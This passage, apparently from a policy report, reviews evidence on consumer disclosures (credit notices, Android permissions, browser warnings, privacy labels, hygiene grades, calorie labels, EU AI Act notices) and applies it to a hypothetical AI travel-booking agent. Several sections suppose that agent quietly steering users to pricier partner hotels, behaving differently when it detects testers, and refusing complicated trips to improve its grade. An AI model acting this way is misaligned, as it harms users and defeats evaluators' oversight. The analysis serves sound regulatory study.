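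The credit card figures helped people judge whether $270 was a lot. They weren't a suggestion to switch, since most payday borrowers have little or no card credit left. Borrowers could act on the message by taking out fewer or smaller loans, without finding another lender. This may partly explain why the comparison worked and the Mexican table didn't. The table also gave interest rates as percentages, leaving customers to work out what they would save. Seira and colleagues wanted to try a message that stated the yearly saving in pesos, but couldn't.

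Clerks asked 6,538 borrowers to take part, and only 1,441 agreed. The records came from one lender, so they would not show whether people had borrowed from a competitor instead, but the dollar message worked about as well in areas with few or no competing shops. A more serious limitation, which Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) points out, is that the experiment held the lender's behaviour constant. The researchers wrote the messages and the chain cooperated. A lender required by law to print them might change its fees or tell its clerks to downplay the figures.

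Bertrand and Morse don't claim that an 11% reduction solves the problem of payday debt. Many borrowers may have ignored the envelope, and a ban on payday loans would protect them. But it would hurt borrowers who may have understood the envelope and still needed the money, for example to repair the car they drive to work.

### A better mortgage form

Mortgages are harder to understand than payday loans because their costs come in so many parts. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007), two economists at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), tested whether a better form could help. They first interviewed 36 recent borrowers, some of whom seemed to discover costs of their own mortgage during the interview.

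They then gave 819 recent borrowers the paperwork for two invented loans and asked questions about it. Half saw the forms in use at the time, and the others saw a three-page replacement whose first page summarised all the main costs.

| | Forms in use | Redesigned form |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of questions answered correctly | 61% | 80% |
| Couldn't find the total up-front cost | 87% | 22% |
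| Missed the charge for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| Couldn't tell which loan was cheaper | 37% | 24% |
| Missed a large final payment | 30% | 30% |

The redesign helped most with complicated loans, and it helped borrowers from mainstream and subprime lenders about equally. This is good evidence that how a disclosure is drafted affects how well people understand it when they concentrate, as Bucher and colleagues found with privacy disclosures. But the participants weren't choosing a real mortgage, and they weren't given the form along with 50 others. Even in these easier conditions, almost a quarter couldn't identify the cheaper loan.

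Disclosure can also make choices worse. In an earlier FTC experiment, Lacko and Pappalardo found that telling people how much a mortgage broker would earn led some of them to choose a more expensive loan. The total cost is what matters to the borrower, and an accurate figure about something else can distract from it. Lawmakers would be unlikely to discover this effect without testing the disclosure first.

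### When to limit and when to compare

These results suggest that limiting what companies can do will usually work better than requiring a notice when people overlook a cost while choosing and few would accept it if asked directly. Over-limit fees meet both conditions. The travel agent's preference for partner hotels probably does too, since hardly anyone would choose to pay €30 more so that the booking company could earn a commission.

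A rule modelled on the CARD Act would let the company put partner hotels first only for users who had switched that preference on. Travellers who never open a system prompt would then see the €380 room first. The rule would have to cover the ranking wherever it happens in the system, and stop the company from hiding the switch in a screen that people approve without reading. Regulators can only restrict practices they know about, which is one reason to give them technical information that users would never read.

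A notice makes more sense than a ban when users reasonably want different things. Some travellers want the cheapest room, while others will pay extra for free cancellation, so banning either option would make some of them worse off. The payday experiment suggests that a notice should give the difference in money over the whole period for which the user will pay, while there is still time to choose differently. "This room costs €30 more than the cheapest one that fits your request" does this, unlike "Results may reflect commercial relationships". A list of the agent's subagents would be even less useful to someone booking a room.

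Even the better sentence might change only a minority of bookings, since the most successful payday loan message reduced borrowing by about a tenth. The company would also have little incentive to word it clearly, so a regulator that wanted the sentence to work would probably have to write it and test it on real bookings.

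## App permissions, the browser padlock and privacy labels

Unlike credit notices, which show people what something costs, a list of an agent's tools would show them what a piece of software can do. Phones and browsers have been giving people technical facts of that kind for years. The closest precedent is Android, Google's operating system for phones, which used to list an app's capabilities before every installation.

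### Android's permission lists

In early versions of Android, an app could use the camera, the contacts list or text messages only if its developer had declared the matching permission. Version 2.2 had 134 permissions. After a user pressed "Download", a final page listed the app's permissions, with large category headings and a smaller label for each permission. The user could accept them all or cancel. Android's designers asked at this point rather than while the app was running because they expected people who saw too many prompts to start pressing "OK" every time.

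In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied whether the permissions page worked. They surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed another 25 in a coffee shop. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People tend to exaggerate their caution, so the researchers also watched the interviewees install a coupon app on their own phones and then asked what had been on the previous page. Of the 24 people they could score, four had looked at the permissions, ten hadn't looked but knew the list was there, and ten had never noticed it.

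Even so, 17% is about 100 times the share of paying software shoppers who opened a licence agreement. The permission page was short and interrupted the user. But it appeared for about 90% of apps, so it rarely helped people distinguish one app from another. Three of the interviewees who ignored it said they used to look.

Far fewer people understood the list. Each survey respondent answered a multiple-choice question about what each of three permissions allowed. Only 8 of 302 people (3%) got all three right. About a fifth of the answers were fully correct and another third were partly correct. The category headings caused many of the errors. The permission to call phone numbers came under "Services that cost you money", and while 35% of people knew that it let the app place calls, 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card. Even respondents who said they had looked at permissions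 got only 30% of answers right, compared with 19% for the rest.

The most relevant result for AI agents is that many interviewees couldn't tell from the permission list what an app was unable to do. The researchers asked each interviewee whether an app they used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Of the 21 whose apps lacked that permission, 11 thought the app could do it anyway, mostly because they assumed that another permission, such as internet access, covered it. One of the 11 had done some Android programming. Readers can learn from a list that an app can't do something only if they know what else could have been on the list.

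More than half of the survey respondents claimed to have abandoned an installation because of permissions. In the interviews, only five people could give details when asked, and two of those five understood very little of the permissions they were asked to explain. Of the 25 interviewees, two paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and had ever acted on them. With so few participants, the true share could easily be 2% or 20%.

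### Asking at the moment of use

In 2015, Android 6.0 began having apps request the more sensitive permissions at the moment of use, as iPhones already did for some data. An app now asks for the user's location when it first needs it, and the user can refuse and still use the app. This addresses one of Felt and colleagues' complaints about the old permissions page, that it gave people no way to connect a permission with anything the app did. Someone who taps "find me" on a map and is then asked for their location can easily see why.

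The change did less to help people understand permissions. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Google Play Store's Privacy Transparency Channels* (Xiang, Pei and Yue, 2025) summarises studies of these prompts on both systems, which found that the prompts explain too little for people to judge the privacy risk or work out what a group of permissions covers. Some developers are also confused about the scope of permissions, so they would struggle to write better explanations.

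Android's designers asked for permissions at installation because they feared that people would click through requests that interrupted a task. That fear was also reasonable, since many studies have found that people do this with security messages. But Felt and colleagues pointed out that people dismissed the installation page in much the same way, and they doubted that dialogs were the right tool either at installation or during a task.

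### What the padlock certified

For decades, browsers showed a padlock beside a website's address when the connection used HTTPS. With HTTPS, the browser encrypts what it exchanges with the site and checks that the server belongs to the address shown. The padlock doesn't show whether the people who run the site are honest. A criminal who registers a near-copy of a bank's address can set up HTTPS for it, and the browser will correctly show a padlock while a customer types a password into the fake page.

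Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 people online for *It builds trust with the customers* and found that 89% had misconceptions about what the padlock means. When asked to judge whether a site was trustworthy, only 23% to 44% referred to the padlock, and those who relied on it probably misunderstood it.

Google had already redesigned the padlock in 2016 because of such misunderstandings. In May 2023, Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) announced that Chrome would replace it with a "tune" icon that leads to the site's settings. The Chrome team, quoted in Vumetric's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* (2023), explained that only 11% of participants in its 2021 research knew precisely what the lock meant, and that nearly all phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords) displayed it.

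The padlock was more useful when few sites had it. A sign helps people tell good sites from bad ones only if it appears more often on the good ones, and once almost every site used HTTPS, the padlock appeared on nearly all sites, good and bad. It was still accurate, but the harm came from what people inferred from it, and a rule that required checking only whether a disclosure is true would never reveal that harm.

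### A warning that protected people without informing them

Chrome also shows a full-page warning when it can't establish a secure connection. Someone may be intercepting the traffic, as apparently happened to Facebook users in Syria, or the website's owner may have misconfigured the site. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, redesigned this warning to help people understand the threat or, if that failed, at least to get them to turn back. They called these goals comprehension and adherence, and considered comprehension more important.

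To make the warning easier to understand, they followed standard advice on writing warnings. The old text explained that the operating system didn't trust the issuer of the site's security certificate. The new text had the title "Your connection is not private" and one sentence about attackers who might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit card numbers. The reading level fell from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh on a standard readability formula.

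They then collected 7,537 answers to short survey questions about this text and the texts in other browsers. One question asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email risked a hacker reading the email or the computer getting malware. With the old text, 37.7% chose the correct answer, that a hacker might read the email. With the new text, 49.2% did, about the share expected from random guessing. Another question asked which items on a list a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. With either text, 18% correctly chose bank statements, and most people thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

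For adherence, the researchers changed the page's appearance. The button to go back became bright blue, and the link to continue moved behind the word "Advanced". They tested the text and the appearance in a month-long experiment on pre-release versions of Chrome, with more than 4,000 warnings in each group:

| Text | Appearance | Share of warnings after which people turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
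| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone raised the share of people who turned back by 1.2 percentage points, and the new appearance raised it by another 26.2. When Google released the grey version to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. People made half of all decisions within 2.1 seconds, so the colour of a button was more likely to influence them than a sentence was.

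This experiment shows the difference between informing people and protecting them more clearly than any of the credit studies. An informed user can tell a warning of real danger from a false alarm and ignores only the false alarm, while a protected user turns back both times. The researchers couldn't see which warnings came from real attacks, so some of the people who turned back must have given up on a harmless page. That is a small loss compared with theft, but better-informed users could avoid it.

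Protection by design also depends on the designer's incentives. Google knew which choice was usually safer and had no obvious reason to want people to make the other one. The booking company in the travel example has a reason to steer people towards the worse choice. It could use the same technique to present the €410 partner hotel on a bright blue button and hide the €380 room behind "Advanced", and this would probably work just as well.

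### Privacy labels in app stores

Apple introduced privacy labels in its app store in 2020, and Google followed in 2022 with a version called Data Safety. Both are short, standardised summaries of the data an app collects and shares, modelled partly on food nutrition labels. By listing kinds of data ("location", "financial info") instead of technical capabilities, they avoid most of the problems with Android's permission page.

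People also understand privacy labels better than privacy policies or permission lists. Xiang and colleagues showed 190 Android users a simulated app store page for one of four real dating or news apps. Following instructions, each person went through Google's label, a shortened version of the app's privacy policy and the list of permissions, which Google still publishes a few taps away. After each one, participants ticked the kinds of data they thought the app might collect. After viewing the label, 75.8% of them got at least four-fifths of the options right, compared with 34.5% after the policy and 37.1% after the permission list.

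The low score for permissions matters for agents because the permission list looks a lot like the label, with short phrases in bullet points. The researchers concluded that people couldn't connect the permissions an app needed with the data it collected. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which gives credit for every option correctly left blank and so favours the source that lists fewer items. The label also did poorly on a more detailed subject. Only 26.3% of participants could accurately say from the label what the app used their data for, compared with 35.0% from the policy.

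These figures are for people whom the researchers had told to open the label. There is little good evidence on how many shoppers open one unprompted. Of the participants, 52.6% agreed that they often reviewed the label before installing an app, but 61.1% claimed the same for the permission list, which takes several taps to reach. Few people look at such things when researchers watch them, so neither figure is a believable measure of behaviour.

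A well-understood label is only useful if it's true, and here the labels do badly. Developers fill them in themselves, and nobody systematically checks them against what the app does. Khatun and Bello (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, compared Google's labels with the privacy policies of 6,051 Android apps, using a language model to extract what each policy covered. They looked at 14 kinds of data, and asked for each whether the label and the policy agreed:

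| | Collecting data | Sharing data |
|---|---|---|
| Label and policy disagreed | 33.1% | 31.1% |
| Only the policy mentioned it | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| Only the label mentioned it | 9.5% | 5.0% |

Most of the disagreements were therefore omissions from the label, which people are more likely to see and understand than the policy. The worst category was the sharing of personal information such as names and email addresses, which 69.6% of apps disclosed in their policy but not on their label.

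There are reasons to read these numbers cautiously. When a policy stated vaguely that the company "may share your information", the researchers counted everything it collected as shared, although they report that the gap between sharing and collection held up under other assumptions. Companies also write policies broadly to protect themselves, so a policy may list data that the app never touches. And the finding that over 90% of apps left something off the label is less striking than it sounds. If each of 14 entries had an independent 23.7% chance of being an omission, then:

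share of apps with at least one omission = 1 − 0.763¹⁴ ≈ 98%

Comparing labels with what apps actually do would give better evidence, and the results aren't reassuring either. *PrivPRISM* (2026), a paper on detecting such discrepancies automatically, cites an earlier study of nearly 5,000 Android apps in which 81% misrepresented their data practices in the label. Xiang and colleagues cite work that found widespread mismatches between Apple's labels and the data that iPhone apps sent. Some of these mismatches are honest mistakes, because developers struggle with Google's abstract definitions and often include other companies' code without knowing everything it collects.

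The permission page was reliable, because Android itself blocked anything an app hadn't declared, but few people could interpret it. Privacy labels are much easier to interpret but less reliable, because nothing stops an app from collecting data that its label omits.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Labels also give people few ways to act on the information. Xiang and colleagues summarise interviews with 24 iPhone users in which one complaint was that Apple's labels weren't connected to any setting. Someone who dislikes what a label lists can only go without the app.

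Since April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency has required apps to show a prompt asking users to allow or refuse tracking before following their activity across other companies' apps and websites for advertising. Without permission, an app doesn't get the identifier that advertisers use to recognise the phone. *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share of US iPhone users whom advertisers could track fell from 72.6% to 17.9%. No other disclosure considered so far has had nearly as large an effect, though the figure doesn't rule out tracking by other means.

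People are almost certain to notice the prompt, have only a few lines to read and can act on the same screen, but understanding is still the weak step of the five. Hutton and Ellis's *Exploring User Motivations Behind iOS App Tracking Transparency Decisions* examined the choices of 312 people. About half said they had refused tracking for privacy reasons, but people who were more concerned about privacy didn't refuse more often than others, which would be odd if the choices were informed. The University of Bath's *Research shows mobile phone users do not understand* reports that some people thought refusing would remove adverts from the app, and others thought agreeing would hand over private data from health apps. Like Chrome's warning, the prompt affected people's behaviour far more than their understanding.

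Apple's consent prompts weren't neutral either. Germany's competition authority found that Apple gave its own apps more favourable prompts than other companies' apps, according to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* (August 2026). The writer Nick Heer, quoted in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026), noticed that Apple puts the refusal button at the top when another company wants to track people, but at the bottom when Apple asks about its own personalised adverts.

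Apple has agreed to remove a warning hand and the word "tracking" from its German prompt and to give app publishers up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026). That limit is roughly 650 words, which would take more than two minutes to read, for a decision people now make in seconds. Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects longer and more complicated requests. Rijo (2026), in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*, reports that apps in the EU will also be able to ask again a year after a refusal. The changes may well be fairer to Apple's competitors, but if more people then agree to tracking, it will be hard to tell whether they were better informed or just worn down.

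### A list of tools shown before an agent starts

Suppose that before the travel agent's first task, the booking company shows users a list: hotel search, flight search, payment, email. If the list fills a page that everyone has to pass, the Android results suggest that perhaps one user in six will look at it. That share would probably fall as people saw similar lists from other agents, and far fewer users would look at a list behind a link.

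Users who read the list of tools would learn little that bears on their booking. A tool that puts partner hotels first can accurately be called "hotel search". Users would also struggle to work out what the agent can't do. "Email" could mean that it can send a confirmation or that it can read the whole inbox. If nothing on the list mentions cancelling, users can't tell whether the agent can cancel an existing reservation. Android had a fixed set of permissions that a determined person could look up, whereas any developer can invent and name a new tool for an agent. Some tools are so general that listing them hardly narrows down what the agent can do. An agent that can operate a web browser can do most of what its user can do online.

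A tool list could be more accurate than a privacy label, because an agent can call only the tools that its scaffolding offers it. If the software generated the list from those tools, the company couldn't leave one out by mistake. A friendlier version written by hand by marketing staff would probably become inaccurate, as privacy labels have. A badge reading "uses only approved tools" would be worse, since many people would take it as a promise that the agent acts in their interest, much as they misread the padlock as a promise about the website.

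The tracking prompt suggests a different design, in which the company picks out the one or two capabilities that could seriously harm the user and asks about those. People can answer "Let this agent spend up to €900 without asking you again?" without knowing what a payment tool is, provided that the default is no and the software enforces the limit. Answering once before the trip is also less tiring than approving every step. But someone other than the booking company should probably decide the wording and the order of the buttons.

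Some people would still read the full list. Of the 25 people Felt and colleagues interviewed, six had learned about an app's permissions from a user review or a news article, and only four looked at the permission page when they installed an app.

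## Restaurant hygiene grades and calorie counts

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades of A, B or C on cards to display in their front windows. The cards avoid most of the problems of contracts and permission lists because diners pass them on the way in, know from school what the letters mean, and can eat elsewhere if a C puts them off. For years the cards were the standard example of a disclosure that works.

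### What makes information usable

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied eighteen disclosure policies and used published research to rate eight of them. They called the Los Angeles grades highly effective, nutrition labels moderately effective, and advance notice of factory closures ineffective. Their explanation starts from habit. People make most choices by routine and won't spend much effort looking for facts, so information has an effect only when it becomes part of the routine. For users, that depends on three conditions:

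- **Value.** The information has to help people get something they already want, and they need a real choice. A hygiene grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant.
- **Compatibility.** It has to arrive in a convenient form, at the time and place of the decision. School ratings would help home buyers more in an estate agent's office than in a government database.
- **Comprehensibility.** People have to be able to relate it to their decision. US employers must post safety sheets about dangerous chemicals, and in one study workers understood only about 60% of what the sheets contained.

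The five steps end when the user acts, but Fung and colleagues apply the same conditions to the company. Customers' reactions have to affect something the company cares about, such as profit or reputation. They also have to fit the way the company makes decisions, which is difficult for a carmaker that takes three or four years to design a car. Finally, managers have to interpret the reactions correctly. A cereal maker that loses sales because of the sugar in its cereal might blame a rival's advertising.

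Some problems don't suit disclosure even when the design is good. According to Fung and colleagues, it works best when all of the following are true:

- A lack of information is a substantial cause of the harm.
- People agree on how to measure improvement.
- The facts are simple enough to communicate.
- Users have the will and the means to choose differently.
- Companies are able to improve.
- It is acceptable for some people to end up better protected than others.

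Leaded petrol failed the last of these tests. Congress banned it rather than requiring labels on the pumps, because lead can cause serious neurological damage in children.

### The Los Angeles grades

In November 1997, a local television station used hidden cameras to show viewers filthy restaurant kitchens. The county's supervisors voted for the grade cards a month later, and the rule took effect a month after that. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, so the main change was that diners could now see the result.

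*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection scores with the tax records of 13,544 restaurants and with hospital admissions across California. It reported that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue hadn't responded to its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

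Hygiene scores can rise because kitchens are cleaner, or because inspectors become more generous once a bad grade costs a restaurant money. Jin and Leslie used the fall in hospital admissions to argue that kitchens really had improved.

### Why the health result is in doubt

Nearly 30 jurisdictions, including New York City and South Korea, have adopted restaurant grading since then. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people cited the illness result in 61% of the adoption debates it identified. Ho and his colleagues had believed the result themselves, but while planning a randomised trial of grades around Seattle, they calculated that hospital admissions vary so much by chance that the trial could easily miss a 20% fall. They collected 26 years of hospital data, where the original study had five, to find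 out why Los Angeles had been different.

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, which served as the control group, as business cards did in Agarwal and colleagues' credit card study. In 1998, hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% elsewhere in the state, which looks like a large effect.

But the two areas wouldn't have followed the same path without the grades. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state in the years before the grades. The main cause seems to have been contamination at a single large egg ranch, and egg producers responded with testing and vaccination. Northern California had no comparable outbreak. Salmonella accounted for 61% of the foodborne admissions in the original data, which began in 1995, just after the peak. The end of the outbreak therefore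 looked like a benefit of the grades. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades at all, but its reported salmonella cases followed almost the same path:

| Cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles starts grading) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

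Ho and colleagues then applied the original model to the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, though none had changed its grading policy. They estimated that this imaginary reform cut admissions by about 24%, compared with about 27% for the real one in Los Angeles.

The original model still produced a large effect when Ho and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of comparing Los Angeles with its neighbours, because the model had a separate flaw. Jin and Leslie had also compared foodborne illnesses with digestive disorders that don't come from food, such as ulcers, and assumed that both followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. In the rest of Southern California, admissions for foodborne illness fell while admissions for the other disorders rose. The model averaged the two into a slight fall, which made the steep fall in foodborne illness in Los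 Angeles look exceptional.

Allowing each kind of illness its own trend removes the effect. In the model's logarithmic units, where −0.19 means a fall of about 17%, the calculation is:

effect of grades = (foodborne change in Los Angeles − foodborne change in neighbouring counties) − (the same difference for other digestive disorders)

= (−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) ≈ 0

The flawed version gives −0.28, or a fall of about 24%.

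After this flaw is corrected, a comparison with the whole state still shows a fall of about 18%. But the original study also left out campylobacter, which rivals salmonella as a cause of bacterial food poisoning. Once Ho and colleagues included it, Los Angeles and the rest of California had similar trends before 1998, and the corrected effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. But they report that the fall is pronounced only when compared with central and Northern California, and is insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. Ho and colleagues tested whether the Los Angeles grades had also made restaurants cleaner in neighbouring counties, which might explain the difference, and found no such effect. The grading rule also dates from 1998, so it can't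 explain why Orange County's cases were already falling in 1996.

The grades may still have prevented some illness, though there is no good evidence of a substantial effect. A few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions for foodborne illness, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even their improved methods could miss a substantial effect.

### What survives of the restaurant evidence

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those findings stand. Evidence from San Francisco also suggests that diners respond to clear hygiene information. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting the city's scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. An explicit alert on the pages of the worst restaurants cut them by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert.

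It is less clear whether higher grades mean cleaner kitchens, because the hospital result was the main evidence that inspectors had not just become more lenient. The share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct. The project also reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. *Fudging the nudge* (Ho, 2012) found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring between inspectors in New York.

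Diners would struggle to notice any of this. Kim and Martin (2021) warn in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?* that people may misread ratings when they don't get clear, repeated feedback on quality. Someone with food poisoning often can't tell which meal caused it. The traveller who paid €410 for a partner hotel gets even less feedback, because they never learn that the €380 room existed.

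### Calorie counts

Like a hygiene grade, a calorie count on a menu appears where people make their choice, but researchers can test it more easily because they can randomise who sees it. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that pools evidence on health. Labels led people to select about 1.8% fewer calories, or 11 fewer in a 600-calorie meal, and the reviewers had high certainty in this small effect. The estimated fall in calories eaten was larger, at 5.9%, but it came from fewer studies and the reviewers had low certainty in it.

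England has required large restaurant, café and takeaway businesses to display calories since April 2022. Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) surveyed more than 6,500 customers as they left 330 outlets, some before the rule and some after. They detected no fall in the calories people bought or ate.

These results are compatible. The English study estimated that purchases rose by 11 calories, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 27 to a rise of 50. The Cochrane review's fall of 11 is well within that range. The English study also had no comparison group, so changes in prices or habits between 2021 and 2022 could have hidden a small benefit. Together, the results suggest that calorie labels have an effect too small to detect in an ordinary before-and-after survey. That effect might still be worthwhile across a whole population, because labels cost little.

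The English labels did inform some people. About a third of customers noticed them, roughly twice the share who had noticed any calorie information before the rule, and customers underestimated their meals by about 60 fewer calories than before. There was no detectable change in what people ordered, whereas Chrome's redesigned warning changed what people did but barely improved their understanding.

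One reason may be that most customers cared about things other than calories, and even an easy-to-read disclosure can fail when readers want something else. Fung and colleagues noted that many shoppers choose food mainly on price and taste, and that people who read nutrition labels tend to be well educated and interested in health. Dieters often looked at fat instead of total calories, then gave up on labels when they didn't lose weight.

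### When companies change the recipe

Labels can also improve the diet of people who never read them, if manufacturers change their products. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies and found that labelling reduced the artificial trans fat in products by about 64% and the sodium by about 9%. It found no significant change in products' total calories or saturated fat. Only a handful of the studies measured what manufacturers did, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

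Trans fat is the clearest case. It raises the risk of heart disease and comes mainly from partially hydrogenated oils, which manufacturers used because they were cheap and kept well. From January 2006, US food packages had to list their trans fat content. Many manufacturers switched to other oils so that they could list zero, and even shoppers who had never heard of trans fat ate less of it.

Besides the label, manufacturers faced pressure from doctors' warnings about trans fat, lawsuits, and New York City's restrictions on its use in restaurants. They also had substitutes that customers would accept, which satisfies Fung and colleagues' condition that companies must be able to improve. It is much harder to take the sugar out of a biscuit without customers noticing. In 2007, Fung and colleagues reported that most food companies had kept selling their fatty, salty and sugary products, sometimes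 alongside a healthier version.

The trans fat rule could also be gamed. A US label can state 0 grams if a serving contains less than half a gram, so someone who eats five servings with 0.4 grams each gets 2 grams from a product labelled as having 0 grams. US regulators eventually decided that partially hydrogenated oils weren't safe in food, and most uses ended in 2018.

Pollution reporting led to a similar mix of real and apparent improvement. A 1986 law requires US factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. Few home buyers or job seekers use these figures, but as soon as the reporting began, executives at some major companies announced plans to cut releases by as much as 90%. Fung and colleagues attribute much of this response to fear of damaged reputations and stricter regulation. Some of the reported cuts came only from new ways of estimating pollution.

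The booking company would probably change more slowly than the food companies did, because changing would lose it the commission it earns by favoring partner hotels. A food company could replace the oil and keep selling the same biscuit.

### A single grade for an agent

A grade for AI travel agents would be easy to display in an app store or beside the first request, but deciding what it should measure is harder. Los Angeles inspectors combine about a hundred criteria into one letter, which works reasonably well because nearly all diners want the same thing from a kitchen. Users of agents have more varied priorities. One traveller wants the lowest price, another wants no mistakes in the dates, and a third cares most about who receives their passport number.

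Leslie gave a similar warning about health insurers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). Some patients want the cheapest provider and others want high-quality care at any price, so a standard rating wouldn't mean the same thing to everyone.

A combined score can also hide the one fault that matters to a particular user. Suppose that accuracy counts for 80% of an agent's score and loyalty to the user for 20%, and that an A requires 90 points. These figures are invented. An agent that scores 98 for accuracy and 60 for loyalty gets:

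0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 60 = 90.4

It earns an A while regularly steering people towards partner hotels.

A narrower measure would tell users more about that fault. Testers could make many bookings and record how much more the agent's choice cost than the cheapest room that fitted the request. In the Lisbon example:

extra cost = (€410 − €380) ÷ €380 ≈ 8%

An average of 8% over several hundred bookings would be useful to anyone who wants a cheap room. It would not cover how the agent handles passport numbers, and it would be unfair to an agent whose partner hotels were better. People would have to agree on what counts as a suitable room before they could agree on the grade.

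The booking company could exploit that definition. It might decide that the €380 room doesn't fit because breakfast isn't included, much as factories reduced their reported pollution by changing their estimates. If its agent were graded on error rate, the company could also improve the grade by having the agent turn down complicated trips, leaving those travellers without help. Similarly, after Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery, more than half of the surgeons in one survey said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

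Software also makes it easier to behave well only during an inspection. A restaurant can't clean a dirty kitchen once an inspector walks in, but a booking company that recognised a tester's account could switch off the partner preference for that account alone. It could also remove the preference from the system prompt before an announced test and restore it the same afternoon. Testers would have to pose as ordinary customers and test again after each significant update, because a new model or a few changed lines in the prompt could make the previous grade wrong.

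## Notices that the user is dealing with an AI

EU law already requires that users be told they are dealing with an AI. This disclosure is much simpler than grading an agent, which would take inspectors, repeated tests and an agreed measure of quality.

### What Article 50 covers

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly learn that they are dealing with an AI. Providers are companies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name. A large provider that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

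The details are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which came out two weeks before the rule took effect. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the Commission, people should get the notice by the start of their first interaction, in a form they won't easily miss. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is a vague word like "assistant". One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, AI companions, and cases where people need to stay in control of an agent's actions.

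A provider can omit the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. The exception covers a code-review chatbot available only to professional developers, but not a helpdesk chatbot whose replies people might take for a human's. Providers also can't rely on it when children, elderly people or others who are less likely to recognise an AI may use the system. Most consumer products will therefore need the notice, including many that nearly all users already know are AI.

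The Commission goes further for agents, which providers must design to disclose that they are artificial, and on whose behalf they act, both to the user and to anyone else they deal with. If the travel agent emails a receptionist at the Lisbon hotel to arrange a late arrival, the email would have to state that it comes from an AI acting for the traveller. Providers often can't predict whom an agent will contact, so the Commission wants the disclosure built in for every situation where the agent is reasonably likely to interact with a person. The agent should also identify itself to the traveller again at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation to pay. The requirement to name the traveller seems to go beyond Article 50(1), which covers only the fact that the other party is an AI, so a court might not uphold it.

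The rule requires disclosure of an AI's presence but not its architecture. It doesn't cover calls between AI systems if no person is meant to receive the output. The Commission lists "this system uses LLMs" (large language models) among the notices that are insufficient on their own, because it doesn't explain what the system means for the user. If the travel agent opens with "I'm an AI and I can book your trip", the booking company has probably met its duty under Article 50(1), but the traveller still doesn't know about the hotel subagent or the preference for partner hotels.

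Companies can also avoid the notice by having employees properly review the AI's replies and send them as their own. The Commission warns that the mere possibility of human review doesn't count, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether an employee reviewed the replies carefully or just clicked "send".

### Companion chatbots in the United States

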